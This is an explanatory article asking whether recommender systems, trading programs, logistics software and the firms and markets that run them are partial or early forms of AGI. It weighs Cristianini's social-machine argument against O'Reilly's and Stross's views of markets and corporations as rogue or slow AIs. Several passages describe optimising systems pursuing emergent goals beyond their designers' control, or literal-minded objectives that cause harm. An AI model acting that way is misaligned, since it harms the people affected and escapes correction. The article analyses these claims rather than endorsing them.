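# Are recommender systems, automated trading and logistics software partial or early forms of AGI?

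## The systems, the term AGI and the question

Recommender systems, automated trading programs and logistics software make very large numbers of routine decisions, mostly without a person reviewing each one. Recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos and products that billions of people see online. Trading programs do much of the buying and selling on stock markets. Logistics software assigns delivery routes, warehouse stock and working shifts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do, from reading a contract to planning a holiday. Writers disagree about how this everyday software relates to AGI. Some think machine intelligence already exists in it, or in the companies and markets that run it. Others think AGI requires a broader range of abilities than any of these systems has.

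A person can encounter all three systems in one ordinary day, though she probably notices only her social media feed, where a recommender system has ordered the posts. Her pension fund sells part of its holding in a company, and a trading program splits the sale into smaller orders and sends them to market. A courier delivers a parcel to her at a time and by a route that logistics software planned the night before.

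### How the three kinds of system work

A recommender system selects and orders items for each user by predicting what the user will do. It bases its predictions on engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, likes and watch time that companies use as a stand-in for what users want. Companies usually keep the details secret, but X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed and a description of the steps. When a user opens the feed, the system first collects candidate posts. Some are recent posts by accounts the user follows. Others come from the rest of the network. To find these, the system turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked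 or muted.

What remains goes to a neural network, which estimates the probability of fifteen different reactions to each post. They include liking it, replying to it, lingering over it, blocking its author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that stands for how much the reaction counts, and adds up the results:

score = sum over all reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

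Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them scores lower. The system then makes some adjustments, including one that keeps a single author from filling the screen. It sorts the posts by score, picks the top ones, removes any that are deleted, spam or violent, and shows the user the rest.

An invented example makes the effect of the weights plain. Suppose only two reactions count, a like with a weight of 1 and a reply with a weight of 10, and the network has made these predictions for two posts:

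| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54 |

Post B comes first, although fewer people would like it. With a weight of 1 on replies, post A would come first, by 0.11 to 0.09, and the order flips once a reply counts for more than one and a half likes. The predictions are the same in both cases, and only the weight, which somebody at the company picked, is different.

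X's own weights have had the same ratio. In August 2026, Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* relayed a reading of the code that put a like at 0.5, a reply at about 5 and copying a post's link to share it at about 20. Such figures go out of date quickly because platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out about an earlier version of the formula. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's description of the latest code, a like was at 0.708 by December, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had risen in four steps since August, from 43.2 points to 55.72.

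*Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the music service Spotify, describes two decades of recommender systems in which the software ranks the options and a person looks over the results and makes the final choice. The researchers expect AI programs acting for users to take over some of that choosing, for instance when someone needs more printer paper.

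Unlike a recommender system, which gives a person a list to choose from, a trading program acts without anyone reviewing its choices first. It takes in market data (recent prices, trading volume, the offers waiting on the exchange), applies a rule or a statistical model, and sends orders. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares. If it offered them all at once, it would run out of buyers at the current price and drive the price down. If it sold them gradually over several weeks, the price might fall in the meantime for unrelated reasons. A program called an execution algorithm spreads the sale out, often in proportion to the trading it expects at each time of day. For a one-day sale, if 8% of the day's volume normally falls in the first half hour, the program plans to sell 40,000 shares then, and it can revise the plan as the actual volume comes in. People set the limits beforehand: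 a lowest acceptable price, a deadline, a maximum share of the market's volume, and conditions under which the program halts and a human trader takes over. The buyer may well be another program, perhaps one that quotes prices to buy and sell all day and earns the difference, or one that forecasts the next price move and trades on that forecast.

Logistics planning is difficult for a different reason, which is the number of possible plans. The planner often knows most of the facts in advance, such as the addresses, the vans and the drivers' hours, but a single van with 20 stops can visit them in 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 different orders, or about 2.4 billion billion. The user specifies the decisions to be made (which van takes which parcel, and in what order), a quantity to minimize (some mixture of distance, fuel and wages) and the constraints any plan must meet, such as van capacity, the hours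 when customers are home and legal limits on driving time. The program then searches for the plan that meets every constraint with the lowest total. It cannot try every plan, so a common method is to start with a passable one and improve it. The program swaps two stops or moves a parcel to another van, keeps the change if the total drops and every constraint still holds, and repeats this until time runs out. This usually produces a good plan but does not prove that no better one exists. Similar methods are used to set warehouse stock levels and staff schedules.

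Each of these systems has an objective, a quantity that its makers built or trained it to increase. For the feed it is the weighted sum of predicted reactions, for the trading programs it is profit or a good average price, and for the van it is the saving in cost. An objective includes only what its makers put into it, so in the worked example a reply counts the same whether the user is delighted or furious.

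### What the terms mean

The term AGI spread in reaction to software that does one thing. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces its popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some researchers felt then that their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines and were focusing on single tasks such as chess, at which the program Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a slight on everyone else's research and adds that many of the narrow projects later advanced the field.

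Definitions still differ in how many tasks they include and how well a system must do them. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform humans in most economically valuable work, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires it to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

A narrow system is software that performs one task or a small family of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives ranking web search results, playing chess and classifying animals as examples. Narrow systems can be very capable, and their tasks can be hard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that concentrates on general-purpose AI, excludes self-driving cars as narrow, although driving in city traffic is complex.

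Generality is the range of different tasks and settings in which a system performs competently. Researchers dispute whether it comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort systems into narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-way division and propose five levels. The choice matters here because a system can be slightly general only if generality has degrees. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that human cognition is not general either. If that is right, most definitions of AGI use a faulty standard, since they measure machines against people.

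In the loose sense, an agent is a system whose choice of actions affects its surroundings. A trading program fits easily, and so does a feed, if its ordering of posts affects what people go on to read. Even a thermostat just about fits. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an AI agent "can plan and autonomously act towards achieving goals" with the tools it has. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a recommender system and still disagree on whether it is an agent, because only one of them requires planning.

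### Partial forms and early forms

The phrase "partial or early form of AGI" combines two claims that need different evidence. A partial form has some of the abilities that make up general intelligence, and an early form is a system from which AGI is later developed.

To decide whether a system is a partial form of AGI, one compares what it can do now with a list of the abilities that make up general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues list ten, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. Almost any system has some small part of these abilities. Even a pocket calculator has a little general intelligence by this count, because arithmetic belongs to mathematical ability, which is one of the ten. Anyone who calls a recommender system a partial form of AGI therefore needs to say how much is enough, or the label will cover most software.

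Whether a system is an early form of AGI depends on its historical connection to later systems, and hardly at all on its own abilities. The Jacquard loom of the early nineteenth century, which wove patterns from punched cards, is an ancestor of the computer, though it could not add two numbers. In the same way, a recommender system might have no interesting abilities and still be an early form of AGI if developers used its methods, data or revenue to build more general systems. Narrow systems can also descend from more general ones. X, for example, adapted the neural network that ranks its feed from Grok-1, a large language model.

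### Intelligent, generally intelligent, dangerous

People often confuse the claims that these systems are intelligent, that they are generally intelligent, and that they are dangerous. A system is intelligent, roughly, if it finds actions that serve its objective in situations its makers did not specify. It is generally intelligent if it can do this across most of the cognitive tasks people can do. It is dangerous if running it can cause serious harm.

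A system can satisfy one of these descriptions without the others. A strong chess program is intelligent in the sense just given, but it has almost no generality and poses no danger. A floodgate controller may follow a fixed rule that involves no intelligence, yet a mistake in that rule can flood a village. A generally intelligent system might be safe or unsafe, depending on its objective and on who can correct or stop it.

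People who merge the claims tend to draw one of two bad inferences. Some conclude that because a feed has damaged public life, something like AGI must be behind it. Others assume that software that just ranks posts or trades shares is too narrow to do more than minor damage. Either conclusion might be true, but it would need its own argument.

### Three views and where they part

One group of researchers holds that a large online platform, software and users together, is already an intelligent agent because it pursues an objective and learns from the results without anyone directing each step. Another group holds that firms and markets are the machine intelligence, and that recommender systems and trading programs are some of their parts. A third view is that all of this software is a set of narrow tools that do their assigned tasks well but lack the breadth that the "general" in AGI requires.

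Much of the disagreement is about what to count as the system. A ranking formula on its own looks like a tool. If the system also includes the hundreds of millions of people whose reactions feed the formula and the staff who revise its weights, it is harder to say what the system can do and whose objective it serves.

The remaining disagreements concern the systems themselves. Some writers think that a system tied to a single quantity that it cannot question cannot be generally intelligent, while others accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Another question is how much these systems change what people do, because a platform that only follows its users' existing tastes is a weak candidate for an agent that steers them. Whether narrow systems are now becoming general matters mainly for the claim that they are early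 forms of AGI. The holders of the three views also disagree about where the danger begins. Someone who expects catastrophe to come as one abrupt event, caused by very capable AI, will look for it in systems more general than a feed or a route planner. For someone who expects it to build up from many smaller harms that wear down a society's resilience, it could already have begun.

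## The case that online platforms are already intelligent agents

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, argues that people who use YouTube may be interacting with a form of machine intelligence, and that they are part of it. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman give the most careful version of this argument in *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (2021). They treat intelligence as a kind of behaviour, as Alan Turing did in 1948. They ask whether a system makes choices that serve a goal, and don't address whether it understands anything.

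### From making choices to being intelligent

Cristianini and colleagues use "agent" loosely, to mean any system whose choices affect its surroundings. YouTube's recommender is an agent in this sense, because it picks a few videos from a huge catalogue, and what a user watches next depends at least partly on those picks.

An agent is autonomous if its own internal processes and states determine its actions, based on its present and past interactions with its environment. It is "heteronomous" if an outside controller chooses its actions, like a clerk who follows the same instructions whatever the result. YouTube records which videos a user watched and for how long, which suggestions the user ignored, and how much time has passed since the last video. Its software uses these records to choose the next suggestions, without an employee selecting them. Cristianini and colleagues think the system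 can be autonomous even though the company chose its goal. They point out that American eels all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each eel has to find its own way there from wherever it is.

An autonomous agent is goal-driven, or "teleological", if an observer can model its choices as depending on expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The agent only has to do better than random, on average, at bringing about some outcome, which then counts as its goal. It doesn't have to find the best action. To use invented figures, suppose a user would watch 2 in every 100 videos picked at random but watches 9 in every 100 that YouTube suggests. YouTube's recommender would then be goal-driven, with views as its goal. Whether software is goal-driven also depends on its environment. If people clicked on videos at random, no recommender could beat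 chance, and the same software would no longer be goal-driven.

Cristianini and colleagues call any agent intelligent if it autonomously makes informed decisions in pursuit of a goal. To include users as well as software, they draw on the idea of a social machine, which Tim Berners-Lee and Mark Fischetti introduced in 1999. In a social machine, people carry out some of the subtasks, and a standard interface governs how they interact and limits what they can do. Assembly lines, auctions and elections are examples. On YouTube, the users' subtask is to choose one video out of several. They choose for their own reasons, and the system uses their choices to decide what to show other people. The recommender and its users together therefore form a social machine that is autonomous and goal-driven, and by these definitions an intelligent agent.

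### Mechanical Turk and the ESP game

Some social machines, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, fail the test. Clients there pay large numbers of people to do small jobs, such as tagging photos or typing up handwritten receipts. The client specifies each job, and the website hands out the work and monitors the results. Cristianini and colleagues classify such services as heteronomous because somebody outside decides what happens at each step. A recommender's goal also comes from outside, perhaps to increase traffic and advertising revenue, but nobody specifies the steps for reaching it.

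Their other main example is the ESP game, which the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004. The game pairs strangers at random and shows both the same image. They cannot communicate, and they score only if they type the same word. The best strategy is to type the word most people would use for the picture, so people playing for points also produce accurate labels for a large collection of images. Cristianini and colleagues report that 5,000 people can label more than 400 million images in a month this way. To reach that capacity, 2,500 pairs would each have to agree on nearly four images a minute, day and night.

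The players want to win, while the system as a whole moves towards a well-labelled collection, a goal the players may know nothing about. The paper compares this to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", by which people pursuing their own interests in a market produce a result that none of them intended. The participants' goals can even conflict with the system's. An eBay auction identifies the buyer willing to pay the most, although each buyer would rather hide that information and pay less. A YouTube user may want ten minutes of entertainment, while the system's choices tend to extend the visit.

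The ESP game is a weak example of autonomy, though, because it matches players at random and so makes no informed choice about who should see which image. *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, a longer, earlier draft by Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, more or less concedes this when it says the game could easily become autonomous once something selected players and images to label as many photos as possible. Recommenders already make this kind of selection, so the case for autonomy has to rest on them, although the game does show that a system can have a different goal from its parts.

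### Where the intelligence is supposed to be

Cristianini and colleagues count the users as part of the machine because the software could not do its job without them. The software has no deep understanding of what is in a video, so it uses other viewers' behaviour to predict what will hold a viewer's attention. Users therefore make, as they put it, the delicate decisions for which no algorithm exists. But none of the users can steer the system, and many don't know that they are contributing to it. Cristianini and colleagues conclude that the intelligence is in the interaction between software and users, much as an ant colony builds a nest that no single ant planned.

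The draft gives the example of spam filtering, where an email's placement may depend on how many other people have treated similar messages as junk. None of those people decided what to do with this email, and the code alone did not determine the result.

The draft also mentions John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a manual. Searle concluded that following rules is not understanding. One standard reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system, including the manual, does. Cristianini and colleagues take no side on that, but they borrow the distinction between a system and its parts to argue that the whole can have a property that no part has.

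The wider boundary creates a problem for their own definitions, which require an agent to affect something in its environment. If viewers are parts of the machine, a viewer's click happens inside it, and it is no longer obvious what the environment is. The problem could be solved by counting a viewer as part of the machine when supplying data and part of the environment when receiving a suggestion, or by looking for an effect further out, such as advertising revenue. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) had drawn a simpler boundary, in which the software is the agent and the user is a separate party whose choices it tries to influence. That version also yields a goal-driven agent whose goals may differ from the user's. The 2021 version adds an account of where the agent's ability comes from. *The Shortcut*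 (2023), Cristianini's book for general readers, treats the boundary as partly a matter of choice. Its chapter *Social Machines* presents collective intelligence as something we may see "depending on how we draw the boundaries of a system".

Sociologists have studied similar systems more cautiously. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, count recommender systems among the "artificial agents" whose behaviour researchers can observe and measure, and they study people and machines as joint systems. They do not assume that these joint systems work well, since combining people and machines can produce correlated errors or weaker cooperation. They also do not infer intentions from behaviour that resembles human behaviour.

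Cristianini and colleagues argue that when a delivery driver's whole contribution passes through an app, a mechanism could replace the driver without affecting the rest of the system. But they also review an experiment, published by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in 2019, in which people repeatedly played a game where each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. Some had a human partner and some a bot, and the experimenters told them, truly or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with a bot. So replacing a person with a program can change how other people behave, at least if they find out.

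That matters more if programs start making some choices for users. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect this, though they think people will stay involved where the experience itself is the point. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) predicts that systems will rely less on guessing what users want from their behaviour and more on explicit requests with conditions that a system can check. For example, a program that orders white A4 paper for under five euros, to arrive by Friday, has stated its needs in full and won't stop to watch a funny video. If much of a platform's traffic came from such programs, it would collect fewer of the unguarded human choices on which the 2021 argument relies.

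The claim that intelligence lies in interaction could still hold after this change. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes recommenders built from several specialised programs, such as a planner, a critic and a subject expert, and locates the system's intelligence in the interaction between them. This is almost the same claim as in 2021, except that software now fills the roles that people had.

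### A low bar

Very simple things count as autonomous on this account. The draft's examples include thermostats, satnavs and automatic doors. The published paper omits these examples, but in it pursuing a goal can still mean just keeping something steady. A thermostat keeps a room closer to the set temperature than random switching would, so it seems to qualify as intelligent, though barely.

Much of this is no problem for the case that platforms are intelligent agents. Its proponents already use ant colonies as an example of intelligent behaviour, and in *The Shortcut* Cristianini extends the idea to plants. He advises readers to compare the intelligences in their browsers "with the snails and herbs in our garden, rather than with us". There is good reason to set the threshold for intelligence this low, because someone who expects machine intelligence to resemble a person may overlook a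 system that is nothing like one but still affects what a billion people see.

Under so broad a definition, the word "intelligent" conveys rather little. To learn something about YouTube, one would need to know how far it beats chance, and in how many kinds of situation. *The Shortcut* sets a slightly stricter test than the 2021 paper, requiring effective behaviour in new situations. The University of Bath's *Social machines*, which announces a lecture Cristianini based on the book, uses much the same test. A thermostat does badly on it because it deals with little besides changes in temperature. A recommender does better because it constantly has to deal with new users and with videos that nobody has seen yet.

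The 2021 paper also claims that many of these systems are outside anyone's control, including their designers', and that users have no more say than the cogs in a machine. The definitions don't require this claim, and the part about designers is too strong. X's staff, for example, choose the weights in its ranking formula. That is a form of control, although the feed is still autonomous in the paper's sense, which allows a designer to set the goal. The paper is more convincing on the limits of this control. There is no general method for finding rules for individual users that will produce a desired result across the whole platform. Economists can do it in special cases such as auctions, using a branch of game theory called mechanism design. Elsewhere, a company can change a weight without knowing how millions of people will respond.

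### Telling a goal from a side effect

Cristianini and colleagues infer a system's goal from its behaviour. They adopt a slogan of Stafford Beer, a theorist of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines, animals and organisations): "the purpose of a system is what it does." On this view, a system's goal is the net effect of its choices, whatever its designers intended. This approach is attractive to outsiders studying a company, because the company's account of its own aims may be wrong or incomplete.

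But if a system's purpose is simply what it does, then every effect it has counts as a purpose. A feed might keep people on the platform longer, and make them angrier, than a random selection of posts would. Making people angry would then be as much a purpose of the feed as keeping them there, and so would draining their phone batteries.

The draft doesn't apply the slogan consistently. It treats the labels that ESP players produce as the purpose of the game. YouTube's users also produce labels, because their clicks and comments sort the catalogue, but the draft calls that a side effect. The 2021 paper describes echo chambers and price inflation as "emergent phenomena", while its conclusion refers to "emergent goals" that designers did not intend and that may drift as new participants join. It is hard to tell whether an echo chamber is a goal of the system or a side effect.

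Cristianini's own worries seem to depend on the distinction between a machine's goal and the damage it does in pursuing it. The chapter *Unintended Behaviour* in his book recalls the fear of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that machines would act like a talisman in an old horror story, which granted wishes in a "literal minded" way. The story is frightening because the owner did not wish for the damage.

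Cybernetics offers a way to separate a system's goals from its side effects. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow, tied purposeful behaviour to feedback, in which a system keeps registering where it stands in relation to its goal and adjusts what it does. One can therefore ask which results a system corrects for. Suppose that false news stories stopped holding people's attention. A feed trained on watch time would soon show fewer of them, which would mean that spreading falsehoods had been a side effect. If the feed instead kept finding new ways to spread them while its watch time fell, there would be reason to call spreading them a goal.

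In *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, Cristianini (2019) asked whether the goal of an agent that learns from clicks is relevance or just clicks. Search engine designers wanted to show relevant pages, but many users would have refused to rate the results, so the designers recorded which links people followed and treated those as the relevant ones. The same technique later moved into recommendation, where the business often depended on persuading users. By the feedback test, the agent's goal is clicks, because the system registers them and adjusts to them but never observes relevance.

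The test requires someone to vary the conditions or inspect the objective, and most companies don't let outsiders do either. An observer without that access can only guess at a platform's purpose from its effects, and may well mistake a harmful by-product for an aim, though the difference may not matter much to the people harmed.

### From intelligent to generally intelligent

None of the 2021 definitions requires a range of tasks, so a system can satisfy all of them by beating chance at a single outcome in a single environment. The paper is an argument that online platforms are intelligent agents. Someone who cites it to show that YouTube is a partial form of AGI needs a separate argument that YouTube is general, even in part.

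Cristianini has not supplied it in later work. In AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023), he raises as open questions whether social machines are superhuman agents and what "general intelligence" would mean. In *The Shortcut*, he denies that there is any "single general way to be intelligent", which suggests that he is wary of the concept of AGI. In a later interview about his book *Sovrumano* ("Superhuman"), published by Justice, Peace, Integrity of Creation, he explains AGI as the ability of one intelligence to handle tasks as varied as translating Latin, diagnosing illness and inventing drugs. He calls it "hypothetical", which he would hardly do if he thought that recommender systems and their users had already achieved it.

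Counting generally intelligent users as parts of a social machine does not show that the machine is generally intelligent, because it can use only what its interface lets through. A YouTube viewer may be able to draft a contract or set a broken leg, but the recommender receives only clicks, comments and watch time. Nobody can ask YouTube and its two billion viewers, as a single system, to draft the contract.

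Mechanical Turk can handle a much wider range of tasks. Its workers can label pictures, transcribe receipts and answer questions, and in principle the service can do any job that divides into small enough pieces. But Cristianini and colleagues exclude it because it lacks autonomy. Their contrasting example chooses its own actions but can do few kinds of task.

A stronger candidate would combine the two. The draft mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Michael Kearns and others for a "crowdsourcing compiler", software that would divide a large problem into subtasks and assign each to the person or program best suited to it. In the draft, a person still supplies the problem, so even this system would be heteronomous. The draft also predicts that social machines will spread into administration, education and governance. More of them would then be in use, but no single one would necessarily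 handle a wider range of tasks. However, the draft also counts bureaucracies and markets as social machines, and a large organisation already handles many more kinds of task than a video feed does.

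## The case that firms and markets are the machine intelligence

The company that owns YouTube can draft a contract, design a data centre, lobby a government and find a tenant for an empty office, because it employs people who can. If general intelligence requires breadth, the company is a better candidate for it than YouTube and its viewers. Several writers argue that such organisations were the first artificial intelligences people built, and that a recommender system or a trading program is a component of one, much as a sales department is.

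### Organisations with goals of their own

In his talk *Emergences*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2019) describes corporations and nation states as hybrids of people and technology. People set them up to serve shareholders, customers or citizens, but Hillis thinks they serve none of these groups exactly. Their goals are "emergent", meaning that they arise from how their parts interact. He gives the example of Facebook, whose business model helped conspiracy theorists organise although nobody had decided that it should.

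The conspiracy groups look more like a side effect than a goal by the feedback test from cybernetics, since there is no sign that Facebook would correct for their decline. Gathering resources is a better example of a goal, because large companies spend money on technology that helps them make more money and look for new sources of income when old ones dry up. In the discussion after the talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod added that companies also try to control their surroundings as they grow. A large restaurant chain, for example, can try to change rules that a single restaurant takes as given.

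It is hard to show that such a goal belongs to the company rather than to the people in it. A contributor to *The UFAI among us*, an online discussion of whether companies are already "unfriendly AI", suggested that if Apple made a lot of money and none of the people who influence its decisions received any, that would be evidence that Apple itself had somehow acquired the goal of making money. But shareholders and executives do receive a good deal of the money, so profit-seeking alone is poor evidence of an emergent goal.

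In Hillis's argument, software lets very large companies stay coordinated, which once took office towers full of people telephoning one another. It also removes employees' discretion. They used to be able to ignore a company rule that was senseless or unkind in a particular case, but now the rule is often built into the software, and they cannot help the customer even if they want to.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the East India Company had done something similar without computers. It relied on schools that taught people to write and do arithmetic the same way, so that one clerk could replace another anywhere in its operations. If Brooks is right, these hybrids existed centuries before the software they now use.

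Hillis also argues that no individual can control such an organisation. He relies on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Hillis states as saying that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. This doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a captain can keep a ship on course without directing every member of the crew, and a government can ban a product without understanding the company that makes it. Later in the discussion, Hillis says that people do have influence and that his concern is the balance of power, which he thinks technology is tipping towards large corporations.

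The psychologist Alison Gopnik questioned whether the goals of these organisations conflict with human ones. As corporations and modern states spread, people on average became healthier and had fewer accidents. Hillis had granted much of this earlier, writing in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015) that organisations continue to serve us, if imperfectly, and that without them we could not feed everyone.

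### The market as a rogue AI

In *Our Skynet Moment*, a chapter of his 2017 book *WTF?*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly makes the more alarming claim that financial markets are a "hybrid artificial intelligence". Skynet is the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. O'Reilly adds the hybrid category to the usual narrow and general kinds of AI. In a hybrid, algorithms collect and shape the decisions of millions of people. He considers Google and Facebook primitive examples and the market the dangerous one.

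On this account, the market's objective is shareholder value, and O'Reilly describes how it came to be. For some decades after the Second World War, Western governments aimed for full employment. In the 1970s they switched to keeping inflation low. Around the same time, Milton Friedman argued that a company's social responsibility was to increase its profits, and the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned that managers tend to put their own interests ahead of the owners'. Companies concluded that they should pay managers mostly in shares. In 1981 Jack Welch, the head of General Electric, announced that the company would sell or close any business that wasn't first or second in its market and growing faster than that market.

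This resembles a machine because the people inside it find the objective hard to refuse. A chief executive who lets the share price stagnate may lose the job or face a lawsuit. Even founders who control their companies feel the pressure, because they pay employees partly in shares and can't recruit good people once the price stops rising. O'Reilly cites the economist William Lazonick, who found that Fortune 500 companies spent 51% of their profits from 2004 to 2013 on buying back their own shares and another 35% on dividends, leaving 14% to reinvest. These figures fit O'Reilly's account of managers' incentives, but they don't show that the whole economy invested too little, because shareholders may have put some of the money into other companies.

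O'Reilly gives two exceptions to this pressure, and both have thrived. The outdoor retailer REI belongs to its customers, and the investment company Vanguard belongs to the funds it manages. Governments have also replaced the objective before, which suggests that people can do so again.

In *What'd I miss?*, a look back at 2017, O'Reilly repeats that capital markets are "the first rogue AI, hostile to humanity". He calls this "an extravagant claim" but says his book supports it. Yet the book says that the market is "not yet intelligent or autonomous". O'Reilly fears that a system will go on pursuing a badly chosen objective precisely because it has no mind of its own. A system could pose this danger without general intelligence. A later essay from his company, O'Reilly Media, agrees that businesses do terrible harm by maximizing share prices, but says that they "aren't intelligent by any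 standard".

### Slow AIs and ancient superintelligences

The novelist Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. According to Boing Boing's summary (2017), Stross thinks corporations show what happens when people build machines that pursue one kind of growth above any moral consideration. He suggests that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers what they fear in their own companies.

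The psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded to a similar argument by the writer Ted Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander accepts that corporations and future AI systems may both be "non-human optimizers" that disregard most of what people value, but he argues that this likeness is no reason to dismiss the fear of AI. By analogy, a fusion power plant would work much like a star, but nobody concludes that fusion plants will never be built because stars already exist.

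Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, makes a more optimistic version of this argument. In a November 2025 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette (*Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*), he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which all have capabilities that individuals lack. One of his examples is *kaizen*, a Japanese system of factory management in which managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers used it to improve their own step. Weyl thinks engineers should build AI to extend relationships of this kind. He thinks digital systems are dangerous when they are cut off from people, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable.

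Weyl's standard for superintelligence is very low, however. A Korean translator and a Portuguese translator can do together what neither can do alone, but it would be odd to call the pair a superintelligence.

In *The Handover*, the political scientist David Runciman (2023) treats modern states and corporations as artificial agents and calls them both "forerunners" and "begetters" of AI. They funded and organised the work of building thinking machines, but that does not by itself make them an early form of AGI, just as the workshop that built the Jacquard loom was not an early computer. Companies would count as early forms only if developers had modelled AI on how companies work, and Runciman's historical point does not require that.

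### Why changing the algorithm may change little

If the goal belongs to the organisation, its software is only one means of pursuing it, and the organisation can switch to another. Suppose engineers adjust a feed so that people spend 5% less time on it and like it better. Advertising revenue falls, and a manager who has to meet a quarterly target asks for usage to be raised again. The engineers may restore the old weights, or another team may send more notifications. Either way, usage and revenue return close to their earlier levels, although nobody wanted to make the product worse.

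This also explains how a company can fail to act on something its employees know. Slate Star Codex points out that Facebook "knows" people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, in the sense that its employees do, but has no incentive to use that knowledge.

The writer Cory Doctorow tells a similar story about Google. According to the technology news site LWN, he said that by 2019 Google had 90% of the world's search traffic and little room to grow. He reads internal memos from the monopoly cases against the company as evidence that Google chose to make search worse. If that reading is correct, a better ranking formula would not have fixed search, because the company had reasons not to use one.

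The explanation has limits. A company may accept a loss this year to keep its users for the next ten years, and a new law or a strong competitor can make a better algorithm profitable. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing services that rank items by similar methods but earn money differently, for example from subscriptions and from advertising. If it is right, the same change to the ranking should last longer at services where it doesn't reduce revenue.

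### Breadth without speed or depth

Groups of people can do things that no individual can. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which treats many more kinds of illness than any one member of its staff. People disagree about how far this goes. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective kind. They do extremely well at work that they can divide into many pieces small enough for one person, such as designing all the parts of a smartphone.

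No matter how many programmers a company hires, they won't write an operating system in a minute, because some steps have to wait for others and each takes a person time to think through. More people may not produce better thinking either. AISafety.info doubts that ten thousand average physicists working together would have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did.

The fullest statement of this objection is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. It argues that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could, but that a company the size of Microsoft that took up the board game Go in 2010 would have played little better than its strongest player. Garry Kasparov likewise won a chess game against a large online crowd that voted on its moves. The entry argues that corporate strategy is more like Go, and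 that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

Pooling ideas from more people brings diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten people's ideas will then average about 115, the best of a hundred people's about 125, and the best of a thousand people's about 132. Going from one person to ten adds 15 points, while going from a hundred to a thousand adds only seven. Even this overstates the benefit to a company, because it assumes that people think independently and that managers recognise the best idea.

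Companies are also less single-minded than the comparison suggests. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of going to prison. A company's rivals, regulators and customers are as clever as its own staff, and it can do little to improve the human brains it depends on.

A commenter on the AISafety.info article replies that clever enough organisation might supply depth and even speed, by making many ordinary minds imitate one greater mind. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but a company that had managed it should be beating its competitors by a very large margin.

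All of this counts against calling companies superintelligent, but much less against calling them generally intelligent, because AGI only has to do most of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Arbital accepts that corporations can use general intelligence because they are made of people. But *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* reports that Luke Muehlhauser, an AI researcher, thought organisations less versatile than human beings. The essay replies that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are effective at getting what they prefer. That supports calling them goal-directed, but it doesn't show that they are versatile. A small bakery can't do most cognitive tasks, but a large company that can hire whomever it needs probably can.

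### Taking the people out

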